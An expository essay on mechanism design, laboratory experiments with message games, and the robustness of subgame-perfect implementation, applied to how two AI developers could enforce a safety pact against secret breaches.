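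Maskin and Tirole point out that efficient contracts in Segal's model meet the conditions of the theorem if the parties are even slightly risk-averse. His pessimistic result therefore depends on the parties being completely risk-neutral. Large companies may be close to risk-neutral, though. If two companies were worth $100 billion each and had logarithmic utility, a gamble that left A indifferent but was as bad for B as losing $100 million would have to swing by about $3.2 billion in each direction.

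No third party receives a fine, so neither A nor B has anyone to collude with over it. Hart suggested, however, that a party could insure itself against the gamble. Maskin and Tirole reply that A and B could keep the details of the randomizing device secret so that no insurer could price the policy.

### Punishing with delay

Risk-neutral parties can use small message costs instead. *Mechanism Design With Renegotiation and Costly Messages* (Evans, 2012) shows that renegotiation hardly limits what an efficient contract can achieve if sending a message has even a small cost, such as time spent at a hearing. The parties can't recover that time by renegotiating later.

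His 2006 draft illustrates the idea with a seller who announces what her good is worth to the buyer. Suppose she announces 14 and the buyer challenges her, claiming it is worth only 10. She then pays him 50, and he names a price of 6. She can accept that price or ask for a delay, up to 250 times. Each request costs her 1, and the buyer must repay her 0.9 of it. If she still hasn't accepted after the last delay, she keeps the good and they bargain over it, splitting its value equally.

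If the good is worth 10, waiting at the last stage would bring her 5, less 0.1 for the final request, so she takes the 6 at once and the challenge succeeds. If it is worth 14, waiting would bring her 6.9, so she would keep asking for delays. Both would rather not waste 250 on those delays, so they settle immediately. But 225 of that waste would have fallen on the buyer. Splitting the saving equally gives him back 125, so his false challenge costs him 100 in the settlement, twice the 50 he collected.

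Evans assumes that both parties know the facts and that they split the gains from renegotiation equally, though other splits also work. If the challenger had all the bargaining power, he could avoid the punishment, and the contract would have to swap the two roles. As with the gamble, no third party receives anything, so the parties can't collude with one over the fines. But the procedure would be strange for A and B, because the pact would have to provide for hearings that the companies should never hold. If each hearing cost $1 million, the pact would need more than 200 of them to make a false challenge cost $100 million.

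### When renegotiation helps

Renegotiation can also help the parties use what they both know. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, study an employer who sees how hard a worker has tried before a court can verify the result. Pay that depends on the result encourages effort but exposes the worker to bad luck. Once the employer has seen the effort, the two can replace the uncertain pay with a fixed sum based on what that pay is worth to the worker. A worker who tried hard can get a larger sum because a good result is more likely. He therefore still has a reason to work hard but no longer bears the risk. If the employer sees the effort perfectly, the parties can do as well as if the court could see it too.

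A and B could use the same idea without any announcements or challenges. In the earlier case, a breach raises the chance of a publicly reported accident at A from 2 to 10 percent. If A promises to pay B $1.25 billion after such an accident, the expected cost of the promise is $25 million if A has complied and $125 million if it has breached. B sees whether A has complied and offers to release it from the promise for about the expected cost. An innocent A would refuse to pay $125 million, and B would lose money by releasing a guilty A for $25 million. The breach therefore costs A an extra $100 million, although no court has confirmed it. B could pay A $25 million at signing to offset what a compliant A would later pay.

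Once B has released A from the fines, A has no further reason under the pact to prevent the accident. In Hermalin and Katz's model this does no harm, because the worker has already finished his task. But if A is still running the dangerous AI system, a release would benefit both companies while leaving the public less protected. The pact would therefore have to allow releases only after A had switched the system off.

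### When both developers have breached

If both companies break the pact, payments between them tend to cancel out. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to each company, and a company that confesses pays the other 150. Both could breach, confess and exchange 150, and each would still have its 100. Only money that leaves the pair can deter a joint breach, and the companies have a shared interest in keeping that money.

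So let a confession cost 150, payable to a third party. A company that falsely reports "clean" and faces a challenge pays 120 to the third party and 40 to its challenger. If both have breached and reported "clean", their payoffs, A's first, are:

| | B keeps quiet | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 100, 100 | −60, 140 |
| A challenges | 140, −60 | −20, −20 |

If the companies decide only once, at the same time, each gains 40 by challenging, whatever the other does. Both therefore challenge and end up with −20, which is worse than the 0 they would get by keeping the pact. If they foresee this, they won't both breach hoping that neither will challenge. This works only if challenges are final. If the companies could agree to withdraw them, they would save the 240 they owed the third party and be back at 100 each.

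Silence is stable if either company can answer a challenge with one of its own. If A challenges first, B can reduce its loss from 60 to 20 by challenging back, so A should expect a counter-challenge. A would then get −20 from challenging and 100 from silence, so it stays silent as long as B does. The pact could remove this threat by having both companies file sealed challenges by the same deadline, to be opened together.

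Sealed challenges work less well if the pact runs for many periods. Suppose that both companies breach in every period and keep quiet, and that a single challenge would end this arrangement and make both comply from then on. A challenge brings A 140 once, while silence brings it 100 in each period. If A values a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, silence pays when

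```
100 / (1 − δ) ≥ 140,   that is, when δ ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29.
```

Most companies care more about the future than that. At a δ of 0.9, the reward for a challenge would have to rise from 40 to more than 900 before a company would challenge instead of staying silent, which would make false accusations far more tempting. A fixed end date helps in theory, because each company would challenge in the last period, which removes the reason for silence in the period before it, and so on back to the start. But if developers expect to sign a new pact when the old one expires, they have no real last period.

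A third signatory that has kept the pact and knows of the breaches is harder to silence, because it can collect the reward for a challenge without fearing a valid one in return. A and B could still use part of their combined gain of 200 to pay it more than 40 to keep quiet. But a clause rewarding whoever reveals a side deal would give all three a reason to expose that payment.

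## Do people tell the truth when they play these games in the laboratory?

Message games rely on people to choose whatever earns them the most money and to expect others to do the same. The sale, for example, works only if a buyer whose lie has been challenged won't give up 1 just to hurt the seller. Economists have tested such games on students who kept the money they won. Many lied, some because they feared false accusations and others because they expected their partners to fear revenge.

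### How many steps ahead people think

Early tests suggested that people struggle to follow long chains of reasoning. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) summarizes two of these tests, both of Abreu-Matsushima mechanisms, which divide a decision into many small stages so that small fines are enough to induce truth-telling. Sefton and Yavas (1996) found that versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than a version with 4, although in theory only the longer ones gave players sufficient reason to be truthful. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) concluded that people take only a limited number of steps of backward induction.

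Ponti and co-authors (2003) studied Solomon's dilemma, in which two people claim the same thing and both know whose it is, but the judge doesn't. They worried that the first player might avoid the best move for fear that the other would respond irrationally. Fear of irrational responses mattered a great deal in later experiments, even in short games.

### A good worth 70 or 20

Because of the early results, Aghion and colleagues chose a game that needs only two steps of backward induction. They ran 16 main sessions with 348 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. Each student was either a buyer or a seller throughout, and the good was equally likely to be worth 70 or 20 to the buyer. The rules were:

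```
Buyer announces 70 or 20
    Seller lets it stand  ->  buyer pays half of what he announced
    Seller challenges     ->  buyer pays a fine of 25 and gets a new offer:
                              a price of 75 if he announced 70,
                              a price of 25 if he announced 20
        accepts  ->  seller gets the price and the fine
        refuses  ->  no sale, and the seller also pays a fine of 25
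```

If the good is worth 70, the players end up with these amounts:

| Course of play | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 70, no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Buyer announces 70, challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Buyer announces 20, no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer announces 20, challenge, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |
| Buyer announces 20, challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

The economists tried to give the mechanism a fair chance. Telling the truth split the gains equally, and the instructions listed the payoffs for every course of play. Revenge was also expensive, since a liar who refused the new offer gave up 45 to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents for every dollar the seller lost.

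Each student played ten rounds with perfect information and ten with slightly unreliable information. Half of the sessions started with the perfect-information rounds and half with the others. No buyer met the same seller twice within a set of ten rounds. Ten units of the game's currency were worth one Australian dollar, so the fine of 25 units came to $2.50.

With perfect information, the later moves went much as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies but fewer than 5% of truthful announcements, and buyers who had lied accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time. Yet when the good was worth 70, buyers falsely announced that it was worth 20 in 30.8% of cases. Given how often sellers challenged, lying reduced a buyer's expected earnings from about 33 to about 23.

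Lying declined only slightly with practice, and the rate was still about 25% in the last four rounds. By then, buyers had largely split into two groups, with 61% never lying in the last five rounds and 17% lying every time.

### The fear of a false accusation

The buyers' behaviour makes more sense if they were unsure how sellers would treat an honest announcement. A buyer who honestly announces 70 makes 35 if the seller lets it stand but loses 25 if she challenges him. A buyer who falsely announces 20 makes at least 20, provided he accepts the new offer after a challenge. Even if he is certain that the seller will challenge a lie, he does better to lie if he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she will also challenge the truth.

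Aghion and colleagues asked the buyers what they expected. Those who thought that sellers were "likely" to challenge the truth were 40 percentage points more likely to lie than those who thought it would never happen. In a follow-up with 90 more students, who played 30 or 40 rounds with perfect information, the economists paid for accurate predictions. For a good worth 70, the averages were:

| | Buyers' estimate | Sellers' behaviour |
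|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge after the truth | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Chance of a challenge after a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

Buyers estimated that telling the truth was worth about 17 to them and lying about 37. In fact, telling the truth was worth about 30 and lying about 26. A buyer who always lies cannot correct this mistake, because he never sees how sellers respond to the truth. Just over a quarter of the buyers lied almost all the time, and they told nearly two thirds of all lies.

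Even when buyers told the truth, their own estimates implied in 73% of cases that they would have made more money by lying. Aghion and colleagues infer that much of the honesty they saw came from a dislike of lying rather than from the mechanism's incentives. This supports designs that depend on a small preference for honesty, such as the simultaneous reports of Kartik, Tercieux and Holden. But it also means that the success rate of about 70% exaggerates what the fines achieved.

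To test whether fear was causing the lies, the economists ran four sessions in which sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70, so an honest buyer of the valuable good was safe. With perfect information, lies fell by about 16 percentage points overall, and to 7.1% among students who had already played ten rounds.

A safety pact could copy this rule by making a confession final. The settle-or-be-inspected game already does so, since B can't challenge A's report of a breach. Fear that B will accuse it anyway therefore can't deter a guilty A from confessing. An innocent A does have reason to be afraid, because it has to report "clean" and hope that B believes it. Aghion and colleagues point out that such simple rules don't work in more complicated settings, where both parties have to reveal something.

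### When the information is nearly perfect

The students learned the good's value from coloured balls. With perfect information, a container holding 20 red balls meant the good was worth 70, and one holding 20 blue balls meant it was worth 20. The buyer and the seller each saw one ball from the same container. In the unreliable rounds, the economists replaced one or two balls in each container with balls of the wrong colour, which made the signals 95% or 90% accurate. A "lie" here means announcing 20 after seeing a red ball, and a "false challenge" means challenging an announcement of 20 after seeing a blue one.

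| Accuracy of the signals | Buyers who lied | Lies that sellers challenged | False challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

In theory, the game can fail here because a challenge can make even an honest buyer wonder whether his own ball was the wrong colour. Among buyers who saw a blue ball and said so, about 30% accepted the new offer after a challenge, compared with almost none under perfect information. That gave sellers a reason to make false challenges. Lying was still a mistake for buyers on average, because sellers kept challenging most lies. Buyers lied because they had become more hopeful of getting away with it and more afraid that telling the truth would fail. Lying didn't decline with practice.

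In a further test with 82 students, the signals were 99% accurate. Sellers made false challenges about half as often as they did with 95% accuracy, but buyers lied roughly as much. Protecting announcements of 70 from challenge also helped less in the unreliable rounds. With 90% accuracy, even experienced buyers lied 27% of the time. B would rarely know what happened inside A with 99% accuracy.

### Revenge at two cents on the dollar

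Aghion and colleagues deliberately made revenge expensive. In a second experiment, where revenge was cheap, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines provoke people to retaliate against legitimate challenges (*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*). Their discussion paper, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), describes the main experiment in detail.

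The seller first chooses how much effort to put into the good. High effort costs her 120 and makes the good worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort costs her 30 and makes it worth 120. High effort creates a joint gain of 140 instead of 90. The buyer sees the value and announces a figure between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. If the seller doesn't challenge him, he pays 70 plus three quarters of the amount by which his figure exceeds 100. If he honestly announces 260, he pays 190, and each of them makes 70.

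If the seller challenges him, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and can then buy the good for 5 more than he said it was worth. If he accepts, the seller gets that price and his fine. If he refuses, there is no sale and she pays a fine of 250 too. In theory, the seller chooses high effort, the buyer announces 260 and there is no challenge.

But among the students at Melbourne, sellers chose high effort in only 57% of the 460 plays over ten rounds. After high effort, buyers told the truth in 37% of cases and understated the value by 60 or less in 54%. Sellers challenged only about a quarter of these small lies. When they did, buyers refused the new offer in 35 of 37 cases, and both players lost 250.

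A buyer who announces 240 when the good is worth 260 saves 15 if the seller doesn't challenge the lie. If she does challenge it, he can buy the good for 245 and recover 15, or he can refuse. Refusing turns her gain of 495 into a loss of 250, before the cost of her effort. He therefore gives up 15 to make her 745 worse off, or about 2 cents for every dollar she loses.

Random mistakes can't explain this many refusals. Accepting pays more, so even a careless buyer would accept at least half the time. Two weeks before the experiment, Fehr and colleagues had given the students a questionnaire about how they respond to hostile acts. After high effort, buyers with above-average scores for revenge were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening 2021, *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*).

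Players in this experiment predicted one another fairly well, whereas buyers in the first experiment lied because they misjudged the sellers. Most buyers (82%) thought sellers were unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so. Among sellers who faced a small lie after high effort, 72% thought the buyer would probably or certainly refuse the new offer.

The fines destroyed nearly all the gains from trade. A buyer and seller together made 7 on average, when they could have made 90 without the mechanism. In ten further rounds, either player could dismiss the arbitrator before the game began. Buyers did so 58% of the time and sellers 16%. Pairs that kept the arbitrator made 56 on average, compared with 94 for pairs without one.

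### Attempts to repair the game

A smaller fine should make people less angry, and Fehr and colleagues tested one by cutting the fine from 250 to 80. They also lowered every price that applied without a challenge by 20. Sellers then challenged every lie they saw after high effort, but 41% of buyers now announced the lowest possible figure, 100, for a good worth 260. These buyers expected a challenge, and nearly all of them accepted the new offer of 105, which left them with 75 after the fine. Telling the truth would have earned them 90 if the seller didn't challenge it, but lost them 80 if the seller did. The smaller fine therefore reduced the cost of lying enough for nervous buyers to lie to protect themselves from a false accusation.

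Cutting the prices while keeping the fine at 250 gave buyers more to lose from a challenge. The rate of small lies after high effort fell from 54% to 16%. But 38% of buyers now overstated the value, apparently to placate sellers who might think the lower price unfair. Buyers also still refused about 80% of legitimate challenges.

The third attempt was better training. The instructions explained the other player's financial incentives at each stage, and every student practised for six rounds against a computer that always made the most profitable move. With the original prices and fines, truth-telling after high effort rose from 37% to 66%. Buyers understood the game better, but many still wanted revenge, and they still refused about half of the legitimate challenges. A buyer and seller together made only 54.5.

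### A model of retaliation

Fehr and colleagues explain this behaviour by adding revenge to what the players want. A player's utility becomes:

```
own money  −  ψ · λ · (the other player's money)
```

Here ψ is the most a fully aggrieved player would pay to take one dollar from the other. The term λ measures how aggrieved the player is, from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the player expects to get at least what the contract promised. Otherwise it is the expected shortfall divided by the largest shortfall the other player could still cause.

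A buyer who is challenged for lying becomes fully aggrieved, even though he deserved the challenge. He refuses the new offer if ψ is above 15/745, or about 0.02. A seller who expects him to refuse can still challenge out of anger, but her revenge is much more expensive than his. She gives up the price of 175 and pays a fine of 250, which costs her 425. The buyer goes from a gain of 85 to a loss of 250, which costs him 335. She therefore challenges only if ψ is above 425/335, or about 1.27.

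The difference arises because the buyer has already paid his fine when he decides whether to retaliate, while the seller can still avoid hers by not challenging him. If each would pay 30 cents to take a dollar from the other, the buyer will retaliate against a challenge, so the seller won't make one and the buyer can safely lie. Fehr and colleagues prove that every three-stage mechanism of this type fails for some such preferences, unless the price it sets is the same whatever the good is worth.

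This also explains why the smaller fine didn't stop the retaliation. With fines of 80, the buyer gives up 15 to take 405 from the seller instead of 745, which is still less than 4 cents for each dollar the seller loses. The number of possible announcements matters more. The new offer must fall between the figure the buyer announced and the next one up, so when the steps are small, a buyer who lied slightly loses little by refusing. A buyer who announces 100 for a good worth 260 gives up 155 by refusing, or about 26 cents per dollar. Consistent with this, buyers accepted 7 of the 15 challenges to their largest lies. A pact that covers only whether a breach occurred should therefore be safer than one that grades breaches in small steps.

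### What revenge would cost A

The same calculation applies to the settle-or-be-inspected game. If A is guilty and insists on an inspection instead of settling, it gives up 25 on average to take 60 from B, or 42 cents for each dollar B loses. Aghion and colleagues report estimates from the Melbourne data that buyers would pay between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from someone who had legitimately challenged them. So an angry management might still retaliate, though this game is much safer than the one that failed.

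A lower settlement would help by making revenge more expensive. Suppose that A pays B 20 to settle instead of 40, and that the fine rises from 60 to 80 so that lying still costs 100. An inspection now costs a guilty A 145 on average, so insisting on one costs A another 45 and takes only 40 from B. B also needs to be more than 50% sure of A's guilt for a challenge to be worthwhile, up from one in three. But a mistaken challenge costs an innocent A 90 instead of 70, and B has less to gain by speaking up.

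### A game that makes the accuser angry

Fehr and colleagues also designed a new mechanism that uses the seller's anger to offset the buyer's. It changes the order in which the players pay:

1. The buyer and the seller announce the good's value at the same time. If the figures agree, they trade at the price for that value.
2. If the figures differ, the seller immediately pays a fine. She then decides whether to challenge the buyer. If she doesn't, they trade at the price for the buyer's figure and she has lost her fine.
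3. If she challenges him, the buyer pays a fine and receives a new offer for the good. If he accepts, the seller gets the price and the buyer's fine. If he refuses, there is no sale.

A seller who has told the truth about a good whose value the buyer understated now has a grievance, because his lie has cost her a fine. She also has less to lose by challenging him. With the original prices and fines, challenging a buyer who is sure to refuse costs her only the price of 175 and still takes 335 from him, so she will do it if ψ is above 0.52, where before it had to be above 1.27. The buyer's own threshold rises only from 2 cents to 3.

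The new mechanism did much better in the laboratory, especially with the intensive training. In the table, truth-telling and small lies refer to buyers' announcements after high effort, and the last column covers all lies that sellers challenged after high effort.

| | High effort | Truth | Small lies | Challenged liars who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 57% | 37% | 54% | 83% |
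| Original game, intensive training | 78% | 66% | 19% | 49% |
| New game | 70% | 75% | 7% | 25% |
| New game, intensive training | 92% | 94% | 3% | 17% |

Sellers were no longer reluctant to challenge. With ordinary instructions, they challenged in 44 of the 47 disagreements where effort had been high and the buyer's figure was too low. The fall in refusals is harder to attribute to the new rules, because more than half of those 47 lies were large, and large lies make revenge more expensive.

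Without the training, the new game also harmed many people who had done nothing wrong. In another 64 plays after high effort, the two figures differed although the buyer had not understated the value. Sellers challenged in half of these plays, and nearly all the challenged buyers refused and paid the fine. With the training, there were only 8 such disagreements, and sellers challenged in 4 of them.

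Simultaneous announcements can also bring back the problem of matching lies. Fehr and colleagues construct an example in which a vengeful buyer and seller both announce 240 for a good worth 260, although the same two people would tell the truth in the original game. This is a serious weakness if A and B would both rather keep a breach quiet. The students had no comparable reason to hide the truth together.

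### Would companies behave like students?

The intensive training is the closest thing in these experiments to having lawyers explain the rules, as companies can. It helped both versions of the game, but the original remained unprofitable and unpopular, and trained buyers still dismissed the arbitrator 57% of the time.

Eric Maskin raised a different objection with Aghion and colleagues. Parties who write their own contract can discuss beforehand how they will play it, which might remove the fear of irrational challenges. Aghion and colleagues agreed that this was important and suggested testing it. The second experiment gives a partial answer, because in its later rounds the mechanism applied only if both players chose to keep it. Among the pairs that kept it, 57% of buyers still told small lies after high effort. However, those students could not talk to one another, whereas two companies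 negotiating a pact would talk for months.

Companies would get less practice than the students, who played ten or more rounds with each set of rules and made some mistakes less often as they went. In the version with lower prices and the large fine, a buyer and seller together lost about 8 per round in the first five rounds and made 98 in the next five. A and B might face only one real accusation during their pact, and would have to get it right the first time. They could rehearse, as the trained students did, but they wouldn't learn from a rehearsal how the other company's managers behave when they are angry.

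Larger stakes could make a company either more or less willing to refuse a settlement. A board would probably hesitate to give up $15 million just to hurt a competitor, and it would have to justify the decision to shareholders. But if refusing cost the competitor $745 million, the board might do it for commercial advantage, even without any anger.

The refusals to take part may be the most relevant result for a voluntary pact. Buyers, who risked being falsely accused, dismissed the arbitrator more than three times as often as sellers, who could avoid trouble by never challenging anyone. In a pact between A and B, each company would be in the buyer's position whenever the other suspected it of a breach.

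Simpler contracts have done better. Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) on option contracts. An option lets one party buy at a price fixed in advance, much as the company could accept or reject the research unit's technique. The results were promising even when the players could renegotiate. Using an option doesn't involve accusing anyone, so players have little reason for fear or revenge. But an option can't reveal a past breach that no longer affects what either company wants.

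## What if the accuser is only nearly certain of what it saw?

Most of the calculations so far assume that B knows what A did. In practice, B might have only the word of an engineer who has left A, or a sudden speedup in A's research, and either could mislead it. In the Melbourne experiments, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that buyers lied more often when the signals were slightly unreliable. Some of that lying was due to the students' mistakes, but small doubts can stop a message game from working even among players who never make mistakes.

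### A seller who doubts her own evidence

Aghion and colleagues return to the sale of a good worth 14 or 10, but let the buyer and the seller each see only a sign of its quality. The buyer's sign is much more reliable than the seller's. Suppose hers is wrong about once in 100 times and his once in 10,000, and that both qualities are equally likely. A million sales would then look like this:

| | Both see "high" | Only the buyer sees "high" | Only the seller sees "high" | Both see "low" |
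|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality high | 494,950 | 5,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Quality low | 25 | 25 | 5,000 | 494,950 |

Suppose everyone expects the buyer to tell the truth. The seller sees "high" but hears him announce "low". She concludes that he saw "low", and in 5,000 of the 5,025 cases where their signs differ in this way, he is right. She lets the announcement stand because, if she challenged it, he would refuse the good and she would end up with about −4 instead of 10.

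The buyer can work this out too. When he sees "high", he can announce "low" without fear of a challenge and pay 10 for a good worth 14. So if the seller trusts him to be honest, he has a reason to lie. More accurate signs don't solve the problem if his remain much more reliable than hers, because she will still trust his announcement over her own evidence.

### Lying some of the time

The seller will challenge only if the buyer lies often enough to make it worthwhile. In one equilibrium with the figures above, a buyer who has seen "high" lies 2.8% of the time, and a seller who has seen "high" challenges 81% of "low" announcements.

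In a million sales, such a seller would hear about 14,000 lies and 5,000 honest announcements of "low". A challenge earns her 15 if the buyer has lied and −4 if he hasn't, so with this mix she averages 10, the same as if she keeps quiet. Overall, she challenges about 80% of the buyer's lies, and at that rate he averages zero whether he lies or is honest.

Aghion and colleagues prove that under this pattern of errors, no equilibrium comes close to having the buyer always tell the truth and the seller always challenge when her sign contradicts him. They note that equilibria with some randomizing may survive. In this one, the harm is small. If the seller's error rate fell to 1 in 1,000 and the buyer's to 1 in a million, the buyer would lie only about 0.3% of the time. But each player is indifferent between the two options, so neither has a positive reason to choose them at the required rates.

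### A buyer who always says "low"

A different pattern of errors allows a much worse result. Suppose almost all errors happen when the quality is low. When it is low, one of the two mistakenly sees "high" 1% of the time, and errors are about 100 times rarer when it is high. If the two signs differ, the quality is almost certainly low.

In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues construct, the buyer announces "low" whatever he sees, the seller never challenges, and he pays 10 for every good. If she did challenge, a buyer who had seen "high" would assume that she had seen "low" and challenged him by mistake. He would conclude that the good was probably worth only 10, so he would refuse to buy it at 6 and take the even chance of getting it free. She would end up with −2 or −4 instead of the 10 she gets by not challenging.

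The buyer's reasoning is strange because the seller's challenge amounts to a claim that the good is worth more, yet he takes it as evidence that it is worth less. A refused challenge would cost the seller 12 if the good were worth 14, and 14 if it were worth 10, so she would have slightly more reason to risk one after seeing "high". A buyer who thought about this might well buy after all, and the seller would then start challenging him.

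The proof uses sequential equilibrium, which adapts subgame perfection to players with private information. Each player must act in their own interest given their beliefs, and small random mistakes must be able to produce those beliefs. This definition doesn't depend on whether some mistakes are more plausible than others, so it allows the buyer's strange belief. The example therefore shows that the theory can't rule out this outcome, but it gives little evidence of how likely the outcome is.

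### The general theorem

The problem extends beyond the Moore-Repullo mechanism. Aghion and colleagues consider any game with finitely many stages and messages, including games where players sometimes move simultaneously. Suppose that, under common knowledge, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game leads to an outcome the rule prescribes. If the rule is not Maskin monotonic, arbitrarily small doubts can create an additional sequential equilibrium that leads to a wrong outcome in some state. Under further assumptions, they extend the result to the kind of games with infinitely many messages that Moore and Repullo use in their general proofs.

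The sale shows how the proof works. Because the rule is not monotonic, the plans that lead to a sale at 10 when the quality is low are also a Nash equilibrium when it is high. When the quality is common knowledge, these plans fail only because the buyer would not actually refuse the good after a challenge. But if he has a little doubt about the quality, he can conclude from a challenge that the good is poor, and refusing it becomes reasonable.

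The theorem covers the settle-or-be-inspected game, because its rule is not monotonic either. Under the rule, A pays nothing if it complied. A ranks that outcome at least as high against every alternative if it is guilty, because it then has more to fear from an inspection. Monotonicity would therefore require A to pay nothing when it is guilty too.

The theorem shows only that some small doubt creates a bad equilibrium, and good equilibria may exist alongside it. Monotonic rules usually avoid the problem, because a one-round game can often be designed so that each party strictly prefers to report truthfully, and a small enough doubt does not change a strict preference. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* calls the theorem the main negative result of its period and the reason monotonicity became the central condition again.

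Aghion and colleagues also use their result to defend the older theory of ownership. In their example, a seller can invest to make a good more valuable, but only the buyer will learn whether the investment succeeded. If the seller owns the good, she can refuse a poor offer and use the good elsewhere. They argue that this option lets a contract bring her investment close to the efficient level, and that no message game without such an option can do as well.

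### When the breach is A's own choice

A safety pact resembles the sale with unequal signs because A knows what it did and B has only indirect evidence. The pact is worse for B because A chooses whether to breach, whereas chance determines the quality of the good in the sale. B can therefore also reason about what A would have chosen.

If B is confident that the pact deters A, it will dismiss any warning sign as a false alarm and won't challenge, so A can breach safely. Kyle Bagwell made the same point in 1995 about firms that hope to gain an advantage by moving first. If the rival's view of the first move is even slightly imperfect and neither firm randomizes, the rival responds to the move it expected and attributes contrary evidence to error. According to Aghion and colleagues, Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that an equilibrium with randomizing can come close to the result under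 perfect observation.

The settle-or-be-inspected game has an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose that a breach is worth 50 to A, in millions of dollars, and that B sees a warning sign after 95% of breaches but also in 5% of the periods when A has complied. As before, B gains 40 from challenging a guilty A and loses 20 from challenging an innocent one. A challenge costs a guilty A 100 and an innocent one 70. If A secretly breaches with probability *b*, and B challenges after a warning sign with probability *c*, both are indifferent when:

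```
B:   40 · 0.95b  =  20 · 0.05(1 − b)        so b ≈ 0.026
A:   50 − 100 · 0.95c  =  −70 · 0.05c       so c ≈ 0.55
```

A breaches in about one period out of 39, which is not bad for a pact that no court could otherwise enforce. But two thirds of B's challenges wrongly accuse A, because B breaks even when one challenge in three is correct. Raising B's fine from 20 to 360 would make 90% of its challenges correct, but A would then breach in 32% of periods, because challenging is only worthwhile for B if A breaches much more often.

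The game also has an equilibrium in which B assumes that every report of "clean" is a lie and always challenges it. A then ends up losing 70 if it complies, 50 if it breaches and lies, and 40 if it breaches and confesses. So A breaches and confesses, and B never receives an honest report of "clean" that might change its mind. If B could observe A perfectly, it would see when A had complied and would not challenge the report, but if its evidence is even slightly unreliable, it can still believe the report is a lie.

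Refunding A's fine when an inspection finds nothing would remove this equilibrium. Complying would then cost A only 13 even if B always challenged A, so A would comply.

### Parties who are sure of their own preferences

Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a Bank of England working paper, argue that the theorem allows for more doubt than is realistic, because people usually know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's. They prove that if each party is certain of its own preferences and nearly certain of the other's, any two-stage game, in which one party moves and then the other, still works, but games with more stages often don't.

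In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, which the worker accepts or declines. The firm wants to pay the high wage only to workers with good alternatives, who would decline the low one. This rule is not monotonic, because both types of worker prefer the high wage. Suppose the low wage saves the firm 10 and a refusal costs it 50. If workers know their own alternatives, the firm offers the low wage whenever it is more than 83% sure the worker will accept. Occasional mistakes about workers barely affect the outcome.

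The result is different if the firm knows how good the worker's alternatives are and the worker is slightly unsure. A worker might see a low offer as a sign that his alternatives are better than he thought, and decline it. The firm then offers every worker the high wage to avoid refusals. Eccles and Wegner conclude that the bad equilibria arise when the party who moves second learns a lot about its own preferences from the other's move.

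In the sale, a buyer who was certain of the good's value to him would buy at 6 after any challenge to a false "low". The equilibrium in which he always gets away with announcing "low" would disappear. But the seller would still trust an honest buyer over her own evidence, so complete honesty would still not be an equilibrium. The two-stage result doesn't apply to the sale because the sale has three stages. Eccles and Wegner also consider a weaker standard, which lets players randomize as long as the right outcome almost always happens when doubts are small. They find that some rules meet only this standard.

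The assumption that A and B are certain of their own preferences is fairly natural, because A knows whether it has something to fear from an inspector. Dropping A's announcement would also cut the pact to two stages, in which B accuses A or keeps quiet and A then settles or accepts an inspection. But A has already decided whether to breach, and that decision acts as an extra first stage. The theorem would cover accidental breaches that occur at a known rate, but not breaches that A chooses because it expects B to ignore the evidence.

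### Reporting before hearing the other side

The seller backs down because she hears the buyer's announcement before she has to commit. A contract can prevent this by making both report at the same time. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) develops a class of two-stage games that do this, called simultaneous report mechanisms. Holden and Kunimoto, two of the five economists, had also worked on the 2012 theorem.

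A simple version appears in work by Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*. It resolves Solomon's dilemma, in which two women, here Anna and Bess, claim the same baby:

```
One woman, chosen at random, is the proposer. The other is the responder.
Both name the mother at the same time.
    Same name        ->  that woman gets the baby
    Different names  ->  each pays a fine, then the proposer answers again:
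        new answer matches the responder's  ->  the woman named gets the baby,

and the responder gets her fine back
        new answer doesn't match            ->  a third party gets the baby
```

Suppose Anna is the mother. She would rather have a third party raise the baby than let Bess raise it, whereas Bess doesn't care who gets the baby if she can't have it. If Anna is the proposer and Bess names herself, Anna will refuse to change her answer. Bess would pay a fine and still not get the baby, so she names Anna from the start. If Bess is the proposer, Anna names herself, and Bess would only incur a fine by disagreeing. The fine can be very small, and the judge needs to know only how each woman ranks the outcomes. In 2025, Gans and Holden published another solution to the same dilemma that also relies on rankings alone.

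In the sale, larger fines are needed because more money is at stake. Let the buyer and seller report the quality at the same time. If they agree, they trade at 14 or 10. If they disagree, each pays a fine of 15, and the buyer chooses between buying at 6 and an even chance of getting the good free. If his choice supports the seller's report, she receives both fines, and otherwise the third party keeps them. The payoffs, the buyer's first, are:

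| Buyer's report, seller's report | Quality high | Quality low |
|---|---|---|
| "high", "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "low", "low" | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "low", "high" | −7, 21 | −10, −10 |
| "high", "low" | −7, −9 | −10, 20 |

If both know the quality, the seller does better by telling the truth whatever the buyer reports, so he tells the truth too. Now suppose that they have the unequal signs from the first table and that the buyer is honest. A seller who has seen "high" expects about 14 from reporting "high" and about −9 from reporting "low". If the buyer reports "low", she will regret it, but she has to file her report before she knows his.

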